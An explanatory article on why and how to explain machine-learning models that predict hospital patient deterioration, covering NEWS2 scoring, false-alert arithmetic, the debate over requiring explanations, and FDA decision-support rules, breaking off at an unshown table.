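# Explaining models that predict patient deterioration from vital signs: the case for it, what clinicians need, and what the evidence shows

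## Models that predict patient deterioration, and what explaining them means

Patient deterioration is a worsening of a hospital patient's condition that leads within hours or days to intensive care, organ failure, cardiac arrest or death. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) examined 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the north-eastern United States, and in 4.6% of them the patient moved from a ward to intensive care or died on the ward. Abnormal readings are often present about 24 hours before the transfer or death, and staff sometimes miss them, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, a study of ward patients.

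Hospitals therefore use early warning scores, which are calculated from a patient's measurements and indicate the risk of deterioration. A nurse can add up some of these scores on paper. Others come from machine-learning models that recompute the risk every few minutes, and people want these models explained because nobody can follow their workings by eye.

### What hospitals measure, and when

On an ordinary ward, nurses measure six things, and do so more often when a patient already seems more ill: respiration rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), which sets out the standard score for adults in England's National Health Service, recommends readings at least every 12 hours when all are normal, every four to six hours when they are slightly abnormal,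 every hour when they are more abnormal and continuously when they are severely abnormal. Blood tests are done when a doctor orders them. In intensive care, monitors record continuously. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) uses records of 231 variables at five-minute steps over seven days, or 465,696 values for one patient.

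The result is a clinical time series, in which many variables are measured repeatedly at irregular times. Some values are missing, and not at random. Lactate, for example, is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues go short of oxygen. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) note in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* that staff tend to order a lactate test only for patients who are actively deteriorating. A missing value therefore usually means that nobody was worried enough to order the test. In data from cardiac intensive care, Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, found no usable lactate value in 55% of five-minute windows and no arterial pH in 62%.

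Developers have to decide what value to use when there is no new measurement. Churpek and colleagues use the last lactate result for 24 hours, then mark lactate as missing. Boulanger uses the last result for eight hours, giving it less and less weight, then enters the middle of the plausible range and flags that number as a filler.

With flags like that, a model can learn from the gap itself. Boulanger measured how much it can learn by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model given only the 29 inputs that record how staff charted and managed the patient, with no physiology, reached 0.767, while one given all 86 inputs reached 0.816. A model that relies on the charting is partly predicting from the staff's own worry,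 which is not much use to them as a warning. But removing the 29 inputs lowered the AUROC by only 0.007, so in this group of patients the vital signs and laboratory values carried nearly all of the same information.

### From points to learned models

NEWS2 is the plainest sort of score. Each vital sign earns 0 to 3 points according to how far it lies from normal, on a chart that fits on one page, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. The nurse adds up the points. A total of 5 calls for an urgent review by a clinician trained in acute illness, and 7 for an emergency one. A 3 on any single sign also prompts a review. Here is an invented patient on two rounds, six hours apart:

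| Measurement | 08:00 | Points | 14:00 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiration rate (per minute) | 18 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 97 | 0 | 95 | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | air | 0 | air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 118 | 0 | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse (per minute) | 96 | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 | alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 37.4 | 0 | 37.6 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | | 5 |

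The nurse now has to call the medical team, and anyone who looks at the chart can see why. NEWS2 is an interpretable model, which means it is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation.

The college's working party deliberately kept the score simple. It considered including age, urine output, pain and existing illnesses but left them all out, sometimes for practical reasons (ward staff do not measure urine output for most patients). It also had to choose a trigger that would neither overwhelm the response team nor fail to call it when patients needed it. It insisted that the score does not replace clinical judgement, and that a worried nurse or doctor should escalate care whatever the total.

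Because the score is simple, it misses some differences between patients. It gives a respiration rate of 21 the same 2 points as a rate of 24. A patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular and often fast heart rhythm that some people live with for years, may get points for pulse on every round. Edelson and colleagues think that models that also use trends probably raise fewer false alarms over chronic, stable abnormalities like this.

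Churpek and colleagues trace how scores grew more complex, from points added by hand to logistic regression and then gradient-boosted trees. Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results, which calls for a calculator or spreadsheet. Gradient-boosted trees are large collections of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, and the prediction is the sum of their outputs. The group's own model, eCARTv5, uses this method. It takes 97 inputs and produces a new score whenever staff enter an observation. In its live test, the median was 74 observations per stay. Neural networks are more complex still, passing the measurements through layers of weighted sums. Yadav and Subbian's small network has about 28,600 learned weights, and the larger one it replaced has 1.64 million. Boulanger combines trees with two neural networks,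 uses a fourth model to weigh the three results, and repeats the calculation every five minutes.

More complex models can predict deterioration better than simple scores, but they don't always. On 1.77 million past admissions, eCARTv5 reached an AUROC of 0.834, against 0.766 for the original NEWS. Edelson and colleagues found a similar gap, 0.895 against 0.829, though staff of AgileMD, the company that holds the US clearance for eCART, co-wrote both studies. Two other commercial AI scores in the Edelson study reached 0.828 and 0.808, no better than NEWS, which a nurse can calculate by hand.

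A boosted-tree model has no column of points, because the contribution of a pulse of 98 depends on breathing, age, oxygen and whatever else the trees combine it with. The reading responsible for a high score may also not be on the screen. The most important input in eCARTv5 is the highest respiration rate of the past 24 hours, so a patient who is breathing normally now can have a high score because of a reading from yesterday evening. Some inputs are not measurements of the patient. In 42% of the windows in Boulanger's study, the input with the largest share in the explanation was an item of record-keeping or care, such as the age of the latest nursing note or the number of active drugs.

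A model can also be opaque because its vendor keeps it secret. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, a validation study, reported that the vendor of one index, recalculated every 15 minutes, had not made its structure, inputs or training public. The vendor could fix this by publishing them. Explanation methods address a different problem, which is that a reader who could see every tree in eCARTv5 still would not know why one patient scored 95.

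### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 1% of patients are about to deteriorate. A model has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of those who will deteriorate, and 90% specificity, meaning that it leaves 90% of the others unflagged. Of 10,000 patients, 100 will deteriorate, and the model flags 80 of them. The remaining 9,900 will not, and the model flags 10% of those, or 990. That makes 1,070 alerts, of which 80 are true: about 7.5%, or one in 13. As a formula:

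share of true alerts = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)) = 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099) ≈ 0.075

Most alerts are false because patients who don't deteriorate far outnumber those who do. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of true alerts to only about 9%, but increasing specificity from 90% to 99% would raise it to about 45%.

Most alerts from real scores are false. At a NEWS of 5 or more, Edelson and colleagues measured 51.5% sensitivity and 94.5% specificity, and 9.5% of alerts were true, which implies that about 1.1% of observations came within 24 hours of a deterioration. When eCARTv5 was set to nearly the same sensitivity, 17.3% of its alerts were true. In the larger set of past admissions that Churpek and colleagues used, the share of true alerts was lower, at 5.4% for NEWS and 9.0% for eCARTv5. The results are a little better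 when counted by patient instead of by observation. Nearly a third of all stays reached a NEWS of 5 at some point, and about one in eight of those patients went on to deteriorate.

Clinicians have to judge each alert knowing that most will come to nothing, and developers offer explanations to help with that judgement. An explanation can help without adding a new measurement, because it lets the clinician check the reasons for the alert against facts that the model lacks, such as that this patient's pulse is always fast, that the blood pressure fell after a new drug, or that the saturation probe had slipped off a finger. If the nurse can see that an alert is based on the saturation reading, and knows that the probe has slipped, dismissing it takes ten seconds.

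This leaves out the 20 patients the model missed, at least in a system like Boulanger's, which computes an explanation only when the risk crosses the alert threshold. Staff may also have noticed the decline before a true alert, and Edelson and colleagues could not tell how often this happened.

### What counts as an explanation, and as a good one

An explanation is information, given with a prediction, about why the model produced it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, an article in the journal *Critical Care*, notes that explainability has no formal definition and that writers sometimes use the term interchangeably with "interpretability". It is useful to distinguish a model that a person can follow directly, such as a points score or a short decision tree, from an opaque model with a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the prediction. *Evaluating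 Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, makes the same distinction. The most common type of post hoc explanation for models that predict deterioration is an attribution, which gives each input a share of the prediction.

A post hoc explanation is calculated separately from the model's prediction, so it can misrepresent how the model reached that prediction. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a clinician, whether or not it is faithful. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement.

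An explanation's faithfulness to the model can conflict with its plausibility to clinicians. The *Critical Care* article describes a model for predicting death in intensive care that was trained on every variable in a large database and used a priest's visit as a strong predictor. A faithful explanation of that model would list the priest's visit, which a clinician would find absurd. A less faithful explanation that listed falling blood pressure instead would look sensible but hide the fault. A plausible explanation can also be wrong about the patient. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) points out that an explanation can be meaningful to its reader and still get the facts wrong.

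Plausibility is easiest to measure when the right answer is known in advance. Lago and colleagues used synthetic mammograms with lesions in known places and checked whether the heatmap for each image highlighted the lesion. Deterioration has no obvious equivalent. A panel of intensive care doctors could mark the readings that worried them, but agreement with the panel would show only that the model and the doctors rely on the same readings. One reason to use a model is that it may detect signs the doctors would miss.

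Actionability is the degree to which an explanation helps a clinician decide what to check or do next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper about language models that explain their own answers, argues that faithfulness must come first because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but that a faithful one may still not help. On a ward, a complete and accurate list of 97 attributions is of no use to a nurse on a night shift. The most direct test, proposed in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), is whether people do their task better when given the explanation. The paper adds that earlier studies suggest they do not reliably do so.

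### Who the explanation is for

A bedside nurse has to decide whether a reading is real, whether to repeat it and whom to call. Under the college's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a registered nurse decides alone whether a score of 1 to 4 needs closer monitoring, and must inform the medical team immediately at a score of 5. The nurse therefore needs reasons brief enough to give in a phone call. The physician who takes the call has to find the cause and choose a treatment, and help with that is much harder to get from a risk model.

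Hospital safety teams and developers look at the model across thousands of patients, so an explanation of one alert does little for them. Boulanger gives an example of a problem for each group. An alert threshold of 0.72, applied to new patients without adjustment, was so high that almost no window reached it. A safety team would have to notice the lack of alerts, because there would be hardly any to explain. The second problem was an input meant to represent the balance of salts and acids in the blood. Its formula always hit its upper limit, so the input was 1.0 for every patient and any attribution to it was meaningless. A developer has to look at the inputs themselves to find this fault.

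Regulators need to compare products, and Lago and colleagues propose a standard scorecard for this. Patients, and families when a patient is too ill to talk, have an interest in understanding and disputing decisions about their care. The *Critical Care* article raises the concern that opaque systems weaken informed consent.

These needs conflict. A developer wants to know that the age of the last nursing note is raising a score, but a physician deciding whether to give fluids can't use that information.

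### Why is it high, why has it risen, what should be done

Clinicians who ask for the reason behind an alert may be asking any of these questions, and the answers differ even for a points score. The invented patient's risk is high at 14:00 because respiration contributes 2 points, and saturation, blood pressure and pulse contribute 1 each. The risk has risen since 08:00 because respiration added 2 points, and saturation and blood pressure added 1 each. Pulse added nothing to the rise because it already scored 1 point at 08:00.

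For a learned model, the difference lies in the reference input, the input against which an attribution is measured. Boulanger's attributions use 100 randomly chosen windows from the training data, nearly all from patients who were not about to deteriorate, so they explain why a patient's risk differs from a typical patient's. For someone with long-standing kidney failure, they may correctly include creatinine, a marker of kidney function, at every update for days, even though the staff already know about the kidney failure.

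The natural reference for explaining a rise in predicted risk is the same patient some hours earlier. *DynSurvX* (2026), which presents a method for explaining models of survival over time, argues that clinicians need to know which factors drive the changes in a prediction. Delta-XAI, a method described in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (2026), a paper on monitoring data centres, attributes the difference between two successive predictions instead of explaining each one alone. An experiment by Yadav and Subbian suggests that comparing two ordinary attributions by eye is a poor substitute. They explained predictions at two consecutive five-minute steps for two patients already in circulatory failure. The attributions from the gradient, occlusion and ablation methods differed sharply between the steps, although little can have changed in the patients. Yadav and Subbian blame the methods, but they tested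 only two patients, and the attributions would also differ if the model's calculation really did jump from one step to the next.

What to do for a patient is a causal question that can't be answered from a risk model alone, because the model has learned which readings go with deterioration but not what happens when somebody changes them. A large dose of morphine would slow the invented patient's breathing, and slowing it to 18 would cut the score from 5 to 3, but the dose could also kill the patient.

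The first NEWS showed every point on the chart, but the points were a bad guide to treatment for some patients with chronic lung disease. These patients retain carbon dioxide, and for them the right oxygen saturation is 88–92% and extra oxygen can be dangerous. The score gave up to 3 points for low saturation, and the college's reviewers heard concerns that staff might give these patients too much oxygen to bring the total down. NEWS2 therefore has a second saturation scale for them, on which 88–92% scores 0 and a higher saturation on extra oxygen adds points.

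## Arguments for and against requiring explanations

Researchers disagree about whether hospitals should refuse to use a model whose predictions cannot be explained. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, found 44 philosophical papers that take a position on this. Seventeen held that medical AI is ethical to use only if it comes with explanations or is interpretable to begin with. The other 27 opposed a general rule, though ten of them accepted that some uses might require explanations, depending for example on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Many of the arguments on both sides depend on what people would do with an explanation.

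An example makes the arguments easier to judge. Suppose a 70-year-old woman is on her third night on a ward after bowel surgery, and at 3 a.m. a machine-learning model puts her risk above the alert threshold. The nurse finds her awake, comfortable and talking. Her respiration rate is 18, her saturation 96% on air, her systolic pressure 112, her pulse 94 and her temperature 37.2 °C. Her NEWS2 total is 1, because of her pulse. The model raised the alert because of a respiration rate of 26 at 19:40, a fall in systolic pressure from 138 the previous morning, and a gap of five hours since the last nursing note. The nurse can carry on with her round, repeat the readings in an hour or call the only doctor on duty, who is covering several wards.

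### Catching a wrong prediction

According to *To explain or not to explain?*, an article on clinical decision support, one benefit people expect from explanations is that clinicians can judge whether to trust an output. This works only if the explanation shows what the model actually used, clinicians can tell a bad reason from a good one, and alerts with bad reasons are wrong more often than other alerts.

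Suppose the screen shows a respiration rate of 26, and the nurse remembers counting it just after the patient had walked back from the bathroom. She can discount the reading, but she still needs to know whether the alert would have fired without it. A list of each reading's share of the predicted risk may not show this, because in a boosted-tree model the effect of one reading depends on the others. An explanation could answer her question by showing the reading, the time it was taken, and the risk recalculated with a normal value in its place.

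This check would miss many false alerts. If the readings are accurate and abnormal but the patient doesn't deteriorate, the explanation will look reasonable. So the argument depends on how many false alerts come from bad readings, or from facts that the nurse knows and the model lacks.

It also depends on how many true alerts nurses dismiss. The model discussed above raises 80 true alerts for every 990 false ones, so about one alert in 13 is true. If explanations lead nurses to dismiss half of the false alerts and 5% of the true ones, 76 of the remaining 571 are true, or about one in eight. If explanations lead nurses to dismiss half of both, the share stays at one in 13, and nurses have dismissed alerts for 40 patients who were about to deteriorate. The empirical premise is therefore that explanations lead clinicians to reject a much larger share of false alerts than of true ones.

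In a 2021 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the best-known case against explaining individual predictions. They accept that explanations can help people study a model in general, but argue that users often cannot tell whether an explanation for one patient is sensible, and fall back on intuition. They recommend that hospitals instead rely on thorough validation, which means testing the model's predictions on patients whose data were not used to train it.

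Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this objection applies mainly to images. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in that part of the picture, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. In health records, each input has a clear meaning. A clinician who sees that body mass index and glucose produced a prediction may have enough to judge whether it makes sense. (Cinà worked part-time for Pacmed, a medical AI company, during the research.)

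This reply works well for the respiration rate of 26. It is weaker for the gap in the nursing notes, which is easy to understand but isn't a fact about the patient's body. Knowing what an input means also doesn't show how the model used it. If the explanation lists the systolic pressure of 112, the nurse may assume that the model responded to the fall from 138, since that would worry her, but the model might have responded only to the low number.

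Ghassemi's other worry is that explanations make people trust a model too much. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk she gave in Toronto in 2020, reports her view that people over-trust AI when they think it can do something they can't, or expect it to reduce a risk. Both situations are common in emergency and intensive care. She cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see the model's formula. Over-trust leads to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice or to miss what it does not flag. Ghassemi would rather tell doctors when the model is likely to be wrong. For example, an alert might include a note that few patients in the training data had had bowel surgery, or that one alert in 13 on this ward is true.

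Cinà and colleagues accept that users misread explanations, but argue that researchers misuse p-values too, yet nobody concludes that they should give up significance testing. They recommend training. But the comparison shows only that a tool can be worth keeping despite misuse. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether explanations do more good than harm when a tired nurse has two minutes to read one.

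### Answering for the decision

A person is responsible for a decision, in the sense that matters here, when others can fairly ask for her reasons and she is in a position to give them. The argument goes that a doctor who acts on a score nobody can explain has no reasons to give. Some of the philosophers Freyer and colleagues reviewed fear a "responsibility gap", in which a patient comes to harm and neither the developer nor the clinician can fairly answer for it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, by Gwénolé Abgrall and colleagues, adds that doctors in intensive care may be unable to act if they have to answer for a decision based on a model they don't understand. It cites a survey in which 71% of intensive care staff disagreed or were unsure that AI could be used reliably in their decisions.

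The nurse, however, has to justify her decision to call or not call the doctor, not the model's number. She could say that the alert fired, that such alerts are right one time in 13, that she examined the patient and found a score of 1, and that she repeated the readings an hour later. That is a respectable answer even without an explanation of the model. Durán and Jongsma, two of the opponents in the review, hold much the same view, that a clinician is justified in using a system that is reliable enough. Kempt and Nagel suggest that a second clinician can resolve a disagreement between a clinician and a model, which is good advice during the day but harder to follow at night.

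Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, raise the further problem that an explanation is not the same as a justification. An explanation describes how someone or something reached a judgement, while a justification gives reasons to think the judgement is a good one. "The model gave a large share to systolic pressure" is an explanation. "Her pressure has dropped by 26 since this morning and she had bowel surgery three days ago" is a justification, and the nurse could find it on the chart without an explanation of the model. The responsibility argument therefore works only if the explanation points her to facts about the patient that would justify calling or not calling.

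Explanations can also make the nurse accountable for more. If the screen had shown the falling blood pressure and she had gone back to her round, an inquiry could ask why she ignored it. That may be fair if she had time to read the explanation and knew what it meant. But Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that companies can profit from a complicated model without being responsible for the quality of each prediction. A vendor that adds reasons to unreliable alerts and leaves the nurse to decide which to trust may be shifting responsibility to the person least able to fix the model.

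The premise to test is that clinicians who see explanations give better reasons for their actions, ones that a colleague could check against the chart. If they mostly repeat what was on the screen, the explanation hasn't made them more responsible.

### Letting patients and families contest it

One argument for requiring explanations is that decisions should be contestable, meaning that the people they affect can challenge them and have enough information to say where they went wrong. It rests on the patient's right to take part in decisions about her own care, since she cannot dispute a reason that nobody has given her. The *Critical Care* article by Abgrall and colleagues warns of a new medical paternalism in which everyone assumes that the computer knows best. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness, which means fairness in how a decision is made as well as in its result, demands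 explanations when AI helps to allocate medical resources. Deterioration models help to allocate doctors' time, because a doctor called to one bedside is taken away from other patients.

Freyer and colleagues report several replies. Herington and colleagues argue that a complete causal explanation is neither necessary nor feasible for informed consent, since doctors can assume only a certain level of understanding in the average patient. Ploug and Holm accept that patients should be able to contest AI diagnoses but think that for this they need to know what data the system used, how well it performs, what biases it may have and what part it played in the decision. A hospital could provide all of this without explaining any single prediction.

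Suppose that the patient's daughter arrives in the morning and hears about the alert. She probably has no view on how a boosted-tree model works, but she may well know that her mother's blood pressure is usually about 110, and that her mother was anxious and in pain when the reading of 138 was taken. Hearing that the alert was partly due to a fall in blood pressure might prompt her to mention this, whereas a general statement about the model's accuracy would not. This gives some support to the argument for individual explanations, provided that they use plain words and name facts that a relative could correct.

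The families with the best reason to complain, though, are those of patients who deteriorated without an alert. A system like Boulanger's, which explains only its alerts, would give them no explanation. For these families to be able to contest the model's predictions, a hospital would also have to keep explanations for low scores, or at least be able to produce them afterwards.

Patients may also care more about accuracy than explanations. The *Critical Care* article cites research in which members of the public put accuracy ahead of explanation for medical decisions such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued explanation more in criminal justice. The research made people choose between the two, though, and those who would give up an explanation for a better diagnosis may still want both. Supporting the argument for explanations requires evidence that patients and families who receive reasons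 find mistakes that staff have missed, or at least understand the decision better.

### Pointing to a next step

An alert that shows only "high risk" leaves the nurse to work out what to do, and clinicians in intensive care often treat syndromes with many causes, such as sepsis and acute kidney injury. The *Critical Care* article therefore suggests that explanations can make a prediction more useful by naming the factors behind it for each patient, so that staff can concentrate on those they can change. Its example is the early-warning models by Lauritsen and colleagues, which predict sepsis, kidney injury and lung injury and explain their predictions in this way.

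One objection to requiring explanations is that a factor that raises the predicted risk may not cause the illness. Even Cinà and colleagues, who defend explanations, say that they are generally not evidence of what a treatment would do, and that an explanation has a causal meaning only if the model does. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2025) concludes that explanation methods describe how a model works but are poorly suited to giving patients actionable advice. In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen think that explainability should have to meet certain conditions before it becomes a moral requirement, let alone a legal one, and that prevailing methods often don't meet those conditions, partly because they cannot guide action.

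For the woman on the ward, this objection is decisive against using the explanation to choose a treatment, but much weaker against using it to decide what to check. The doctor cannot tell from "systolic pressure has fallen" whether to give fluids, because the cause might be bleeding, infection from a leak in the bowel, or an extra dose of a blood pressure drug. The nurse can still use it as a reason to measure the pressure again, look at the drug chart and check the patient's abdomen, because deciding what to check requires only that the reading be real and relevant.

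The explanation would therefore have to name something a nurse can check within a few minutes, such as respiration rate or blood pressure. A gap in the nursing notes doesn't qualify. It may prompt her to write a note, but that would lower the risk score without helping the patient. This argument assumes only that staff who see the reasons for an alert make the right checks sooner, or make fewer useless ones, than staff who see only the alert. That may be false, since a nurse who responds to any alert by taking a full set of readings would measure blood pressure again anyway.

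### Finding faults before they do harm

The argument that critics dispute least is that explanations help people find flaws in models. Ghassemi, one of the critics, wants hospitals to use explanations to audit models and catch their biases. In a study described in the *Critical Care* article, DeGrave and colleagues found that some models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on the "R" that marks the right side of the image. Rudin gives a similar example, in which Zech and colleagues noticed that a neural network was using the word "portable" on X-rays, which identified the type of machine. Such shortcuts predict the outcome in the records without measuring the illness.

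Validation can fail to detect that a model relies on a shortcut. The model that used priests' visits to predict death would pass any test on patients from a hospital where priests keep visiting the dying. A test at a second hospital may reveal a drop in accuracy but not its cause, which a faithful explanation can reveal. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) cautions that explanations cannot guarantee that a model has the qualities people want. Freyer and colleagues also record the objection that an explanation that shows no problem may reassure an auditor who should keep looking.

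Developers and hospital safety teams can monitor a model by computing explanations for thousands of past patients, without showing any to the nurse who receives an alert. Cinà and colleagues want nurses to see explanations too, because users who notice odd reasons can report them and so help to monitor the model. That might work if a nurse could press a button to report that an alert was based on the age of her own note, and if somebody read the reports. Otherwise, the monitoring argument supports requiring developers and hospitals to compute explanations, but not to show them at the bedside.

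The 2022 version of *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, by Cinà and colleagues, said that developers discard the vast majority of models before testing because explanation techniques show them to be clinically implausible. The 2025 version says only that developers may discard some, and neither version gives a figure. The earlier version also called explanation research "our main tool against loss of control", which became "a useful tool" in 2025. The argument for requiring explanations needs evidence that they reveal faults that testing on data from other hospitals, later years and subgroups of patients would miss or find too late.

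### Medicine already uses what it cannot explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that requiring explanations from AI holds it to a standard that medicine does not meet. As Hatherley and colleagues summarise his examples, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor knows why. London concludes that if simpler models are less accurate, a general preference for them, with no assurance of some other benefit to patients, is "simply a lethal prejudice".

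The *Critical Care* article adds that intensive care doctors often decide to admit a patient partly on intuition they couldn't put into words. Wards also accept intuition from nurses. Under the NEWS2 guidance, "she doesn't look right to me" is reason enough for a nurse to call a doctor. There seems little reason to require a better explanation from a reliable model, although a doctor on the phone can ask a nurse further questions.

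London's argument would be very strong if a trial had shown that calling a doctor for every such alert saves lives. The nurse should then call at 3 a.m., and a plausible explanation that talked her out of it would be dangerous. Without such a trial, the comparison with aspirin is less apt, because a drug trial measures what happens to the patients who take the drug, while validation usually measures how well a model ranks patients. Hatherley and colleagues stress that better predictions do not necessarily produce better outcomes, because outcomes depend on how clinicians respond. Suppose that an opaque model flags 60 of every 100 patients who will deteriorate, and staff act on half of those alerts and help 30 patients. If a simpler model flags only 50 but staff understand it and act on 70% of its alerts, they help 35. These numbers are invented, and others could favor the opaque model, so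 London's argument and this reply both depend on how staff behave.

Models also fail in ways that drugs don't. Cinà and colleagues point out that a model can rest on associations that have nothing to do with illness, and can become unreliable when its input data change. A hospital's new charting system could cause such a change, but it would not stop aspirin from working. Cinà and colleagues also compare AI with radiography machines, which only trained specialists may operate because someone has to control the ways the machines can fail. But a radiographer knows how the machine works and when it goes wrong, and does not get an explanation of each image. The comparison therefore supports training staff in a model's known weaknesses, which is close to what Ghassemi wants, more than it supports requiring explanations.

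Cinà and colleagues also note that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often study unrepresentative patients, and mostly fail, so hospitals should be careful about starting trials of tools that nobody understands. This is a reason to examine a model before a trial, but they agree that explanations cannot replace validation.

According to the *Critical Care* article, speed and accuracy may matter more than understanding in at least one use, the Hypotension Prediction Index. This commercial product forecasts low blood pressure during operations from the shape of the arterial pressure wave, and has no simple physiological explanation. An anaesthetist watching the pressure on a monitor can soon see what it does next, whereas a ward nurse may wait hours to find out whether an alert was right, and may never find out if she acts on it.

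### Using an interpretable model from the start

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects opaque models, with or without explanations attached. She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong about the model in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one patient in ten, and the clinician doesn't know which one.

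An explanation model can reproduce a model's predictions without being faithful to it, because the two may use different inputs. Suppose that a deterioration model uses respiration rate and ignores oxygen treatment. Patients on oxygen tend to breathe faster, so a simple rule based on oxygen could match many of the model's predictions. The nurse would then see oxygen treatment listed as the reason her patient is at risk. Rudin would call such a rule a summary of the predictions, not an explanation.

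Her most relevant point for a patient who looks well is that information outside the database is hard to combine with an opaque model's prediction. The nurse knows that the woman is comfortable and talking, and has to decide how far this should lower the estimated risk. With a points score, she can see that these observations count only towards the points for consciousness, so she can take them into account herself. With an opaque model, she can't tell whether the prediction already reflects them. If the model uses how often staff chart, and staff chart less for patients who look well, lowering the estimate again would count the same fact twice.

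Complicated models also leave more room for input errors. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, has more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. At the same error rate, a model with 97 inputs, like eCARTv5, would have at least one wrong input in 62% of calculations (1 − 0.99⁹⁷), and NEWS2, with seven, in about 7%. Many of these errors would barely change the predicted risk, and monitors can send some readings automatically, but a nurse has little chance of spotting an important error among 97 inputs.

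The main question is whether interpretable models predict as well as black boxes. Rudin says there is often no significant difference for structured data with meaningful inputs, and that she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needs a black box. In her work on New York's electrical grid, methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and she gained more by understanding the results and correcting the data. Cinà and colleagues agree that developers should use a simple model whenever possible. Some objections still apply to interpretable models, however. In the experiment Ghassemi cited, people missed obvious errors even though the model's formula was visible.

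Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. Among the scores that Edelson and colleagues compared, it would rule out the two commercial products that did no better than NEWS and allow eCARTv5, which did better. But NEWS is a weak comparison, because experts designed it for nurses to add up by hand. A fairer one would be a short points score that a computer had fitted to the same records, using inputs such as the highest respiration rate of the past 24 hours, which eCARTv5 already calculates and any nurse can understand. Rudin's milder rule would require developers to report the accuracy of such an interpretable model alongside that of their own. Hospitals could then see how many more patients the black box finds and decide whether that justifies alerts that nurses cannot check.

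## What law and regulators ask for

Neither of Rudin's rules is law in the United States or the European Union. Under US law, whether a clinician can check the reasons behind software's advice mainly affects whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. EU law requires developers of medical AI to give hospitals enough information to interpret its output. It also gives patients a right to an explanation of some decisions, though probably not of a nurse's response to an alarm on a ward.

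### When decision-support software escapes device rules

In December 2016 Congress took some software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The text is section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which govinfo publishes for the US government. The FDA explains how it reads the section in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document it issued on 29 January. Guidance doesn't bind anyone, but it tells companies what the agency intends to enforce. Software for health professionals stays outside device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

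1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a professional's decision or recommends options, and does not direct her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

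The fourth criterion is the one that concerns explanation, and urgent tasks fail it. The FDA's reason is that a professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of a recommendation when the decision is critical and time-sensitive. It adds that automation bias grows when people have to act urgently, and supports this with a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. (Experiments with clinicians have since measured the bias directly, and a later section covers them.)

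The first criterion depends on what counts as a pattern. The FDA uses the term for repeated or sequential measurements of a signal, such as an electrocardiogram trace or continuous glucose monitor readings. Routine vital signs taken at separate encounters generally don't count. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two, and its examples show only roughly where the line falls. Hourly heart rate and oxygen saturation are a pattern, even if the software reads them from the patient's record rather than the monitor. So are repeated blood tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, over 24 hours. Daily heart rate, saturation and blood pressure apparently don't count as one.

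This is a problem for software on an ordinary ward, where nurses take readings more often from sicker patients. The same model would analyse something close to routine vital signs for a stable patient and something close to a pattern for one who needs hourly readings, so a developer who wants it to work for both can't count on meeting the first criterion.

### A deterioration alarm under the test

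Two FDA officials, Danielle Faruq and Aneesh Deoras, went through the agency's examples in a March 2026 presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The table combines the FDA's position on each example with the reasons they gave.

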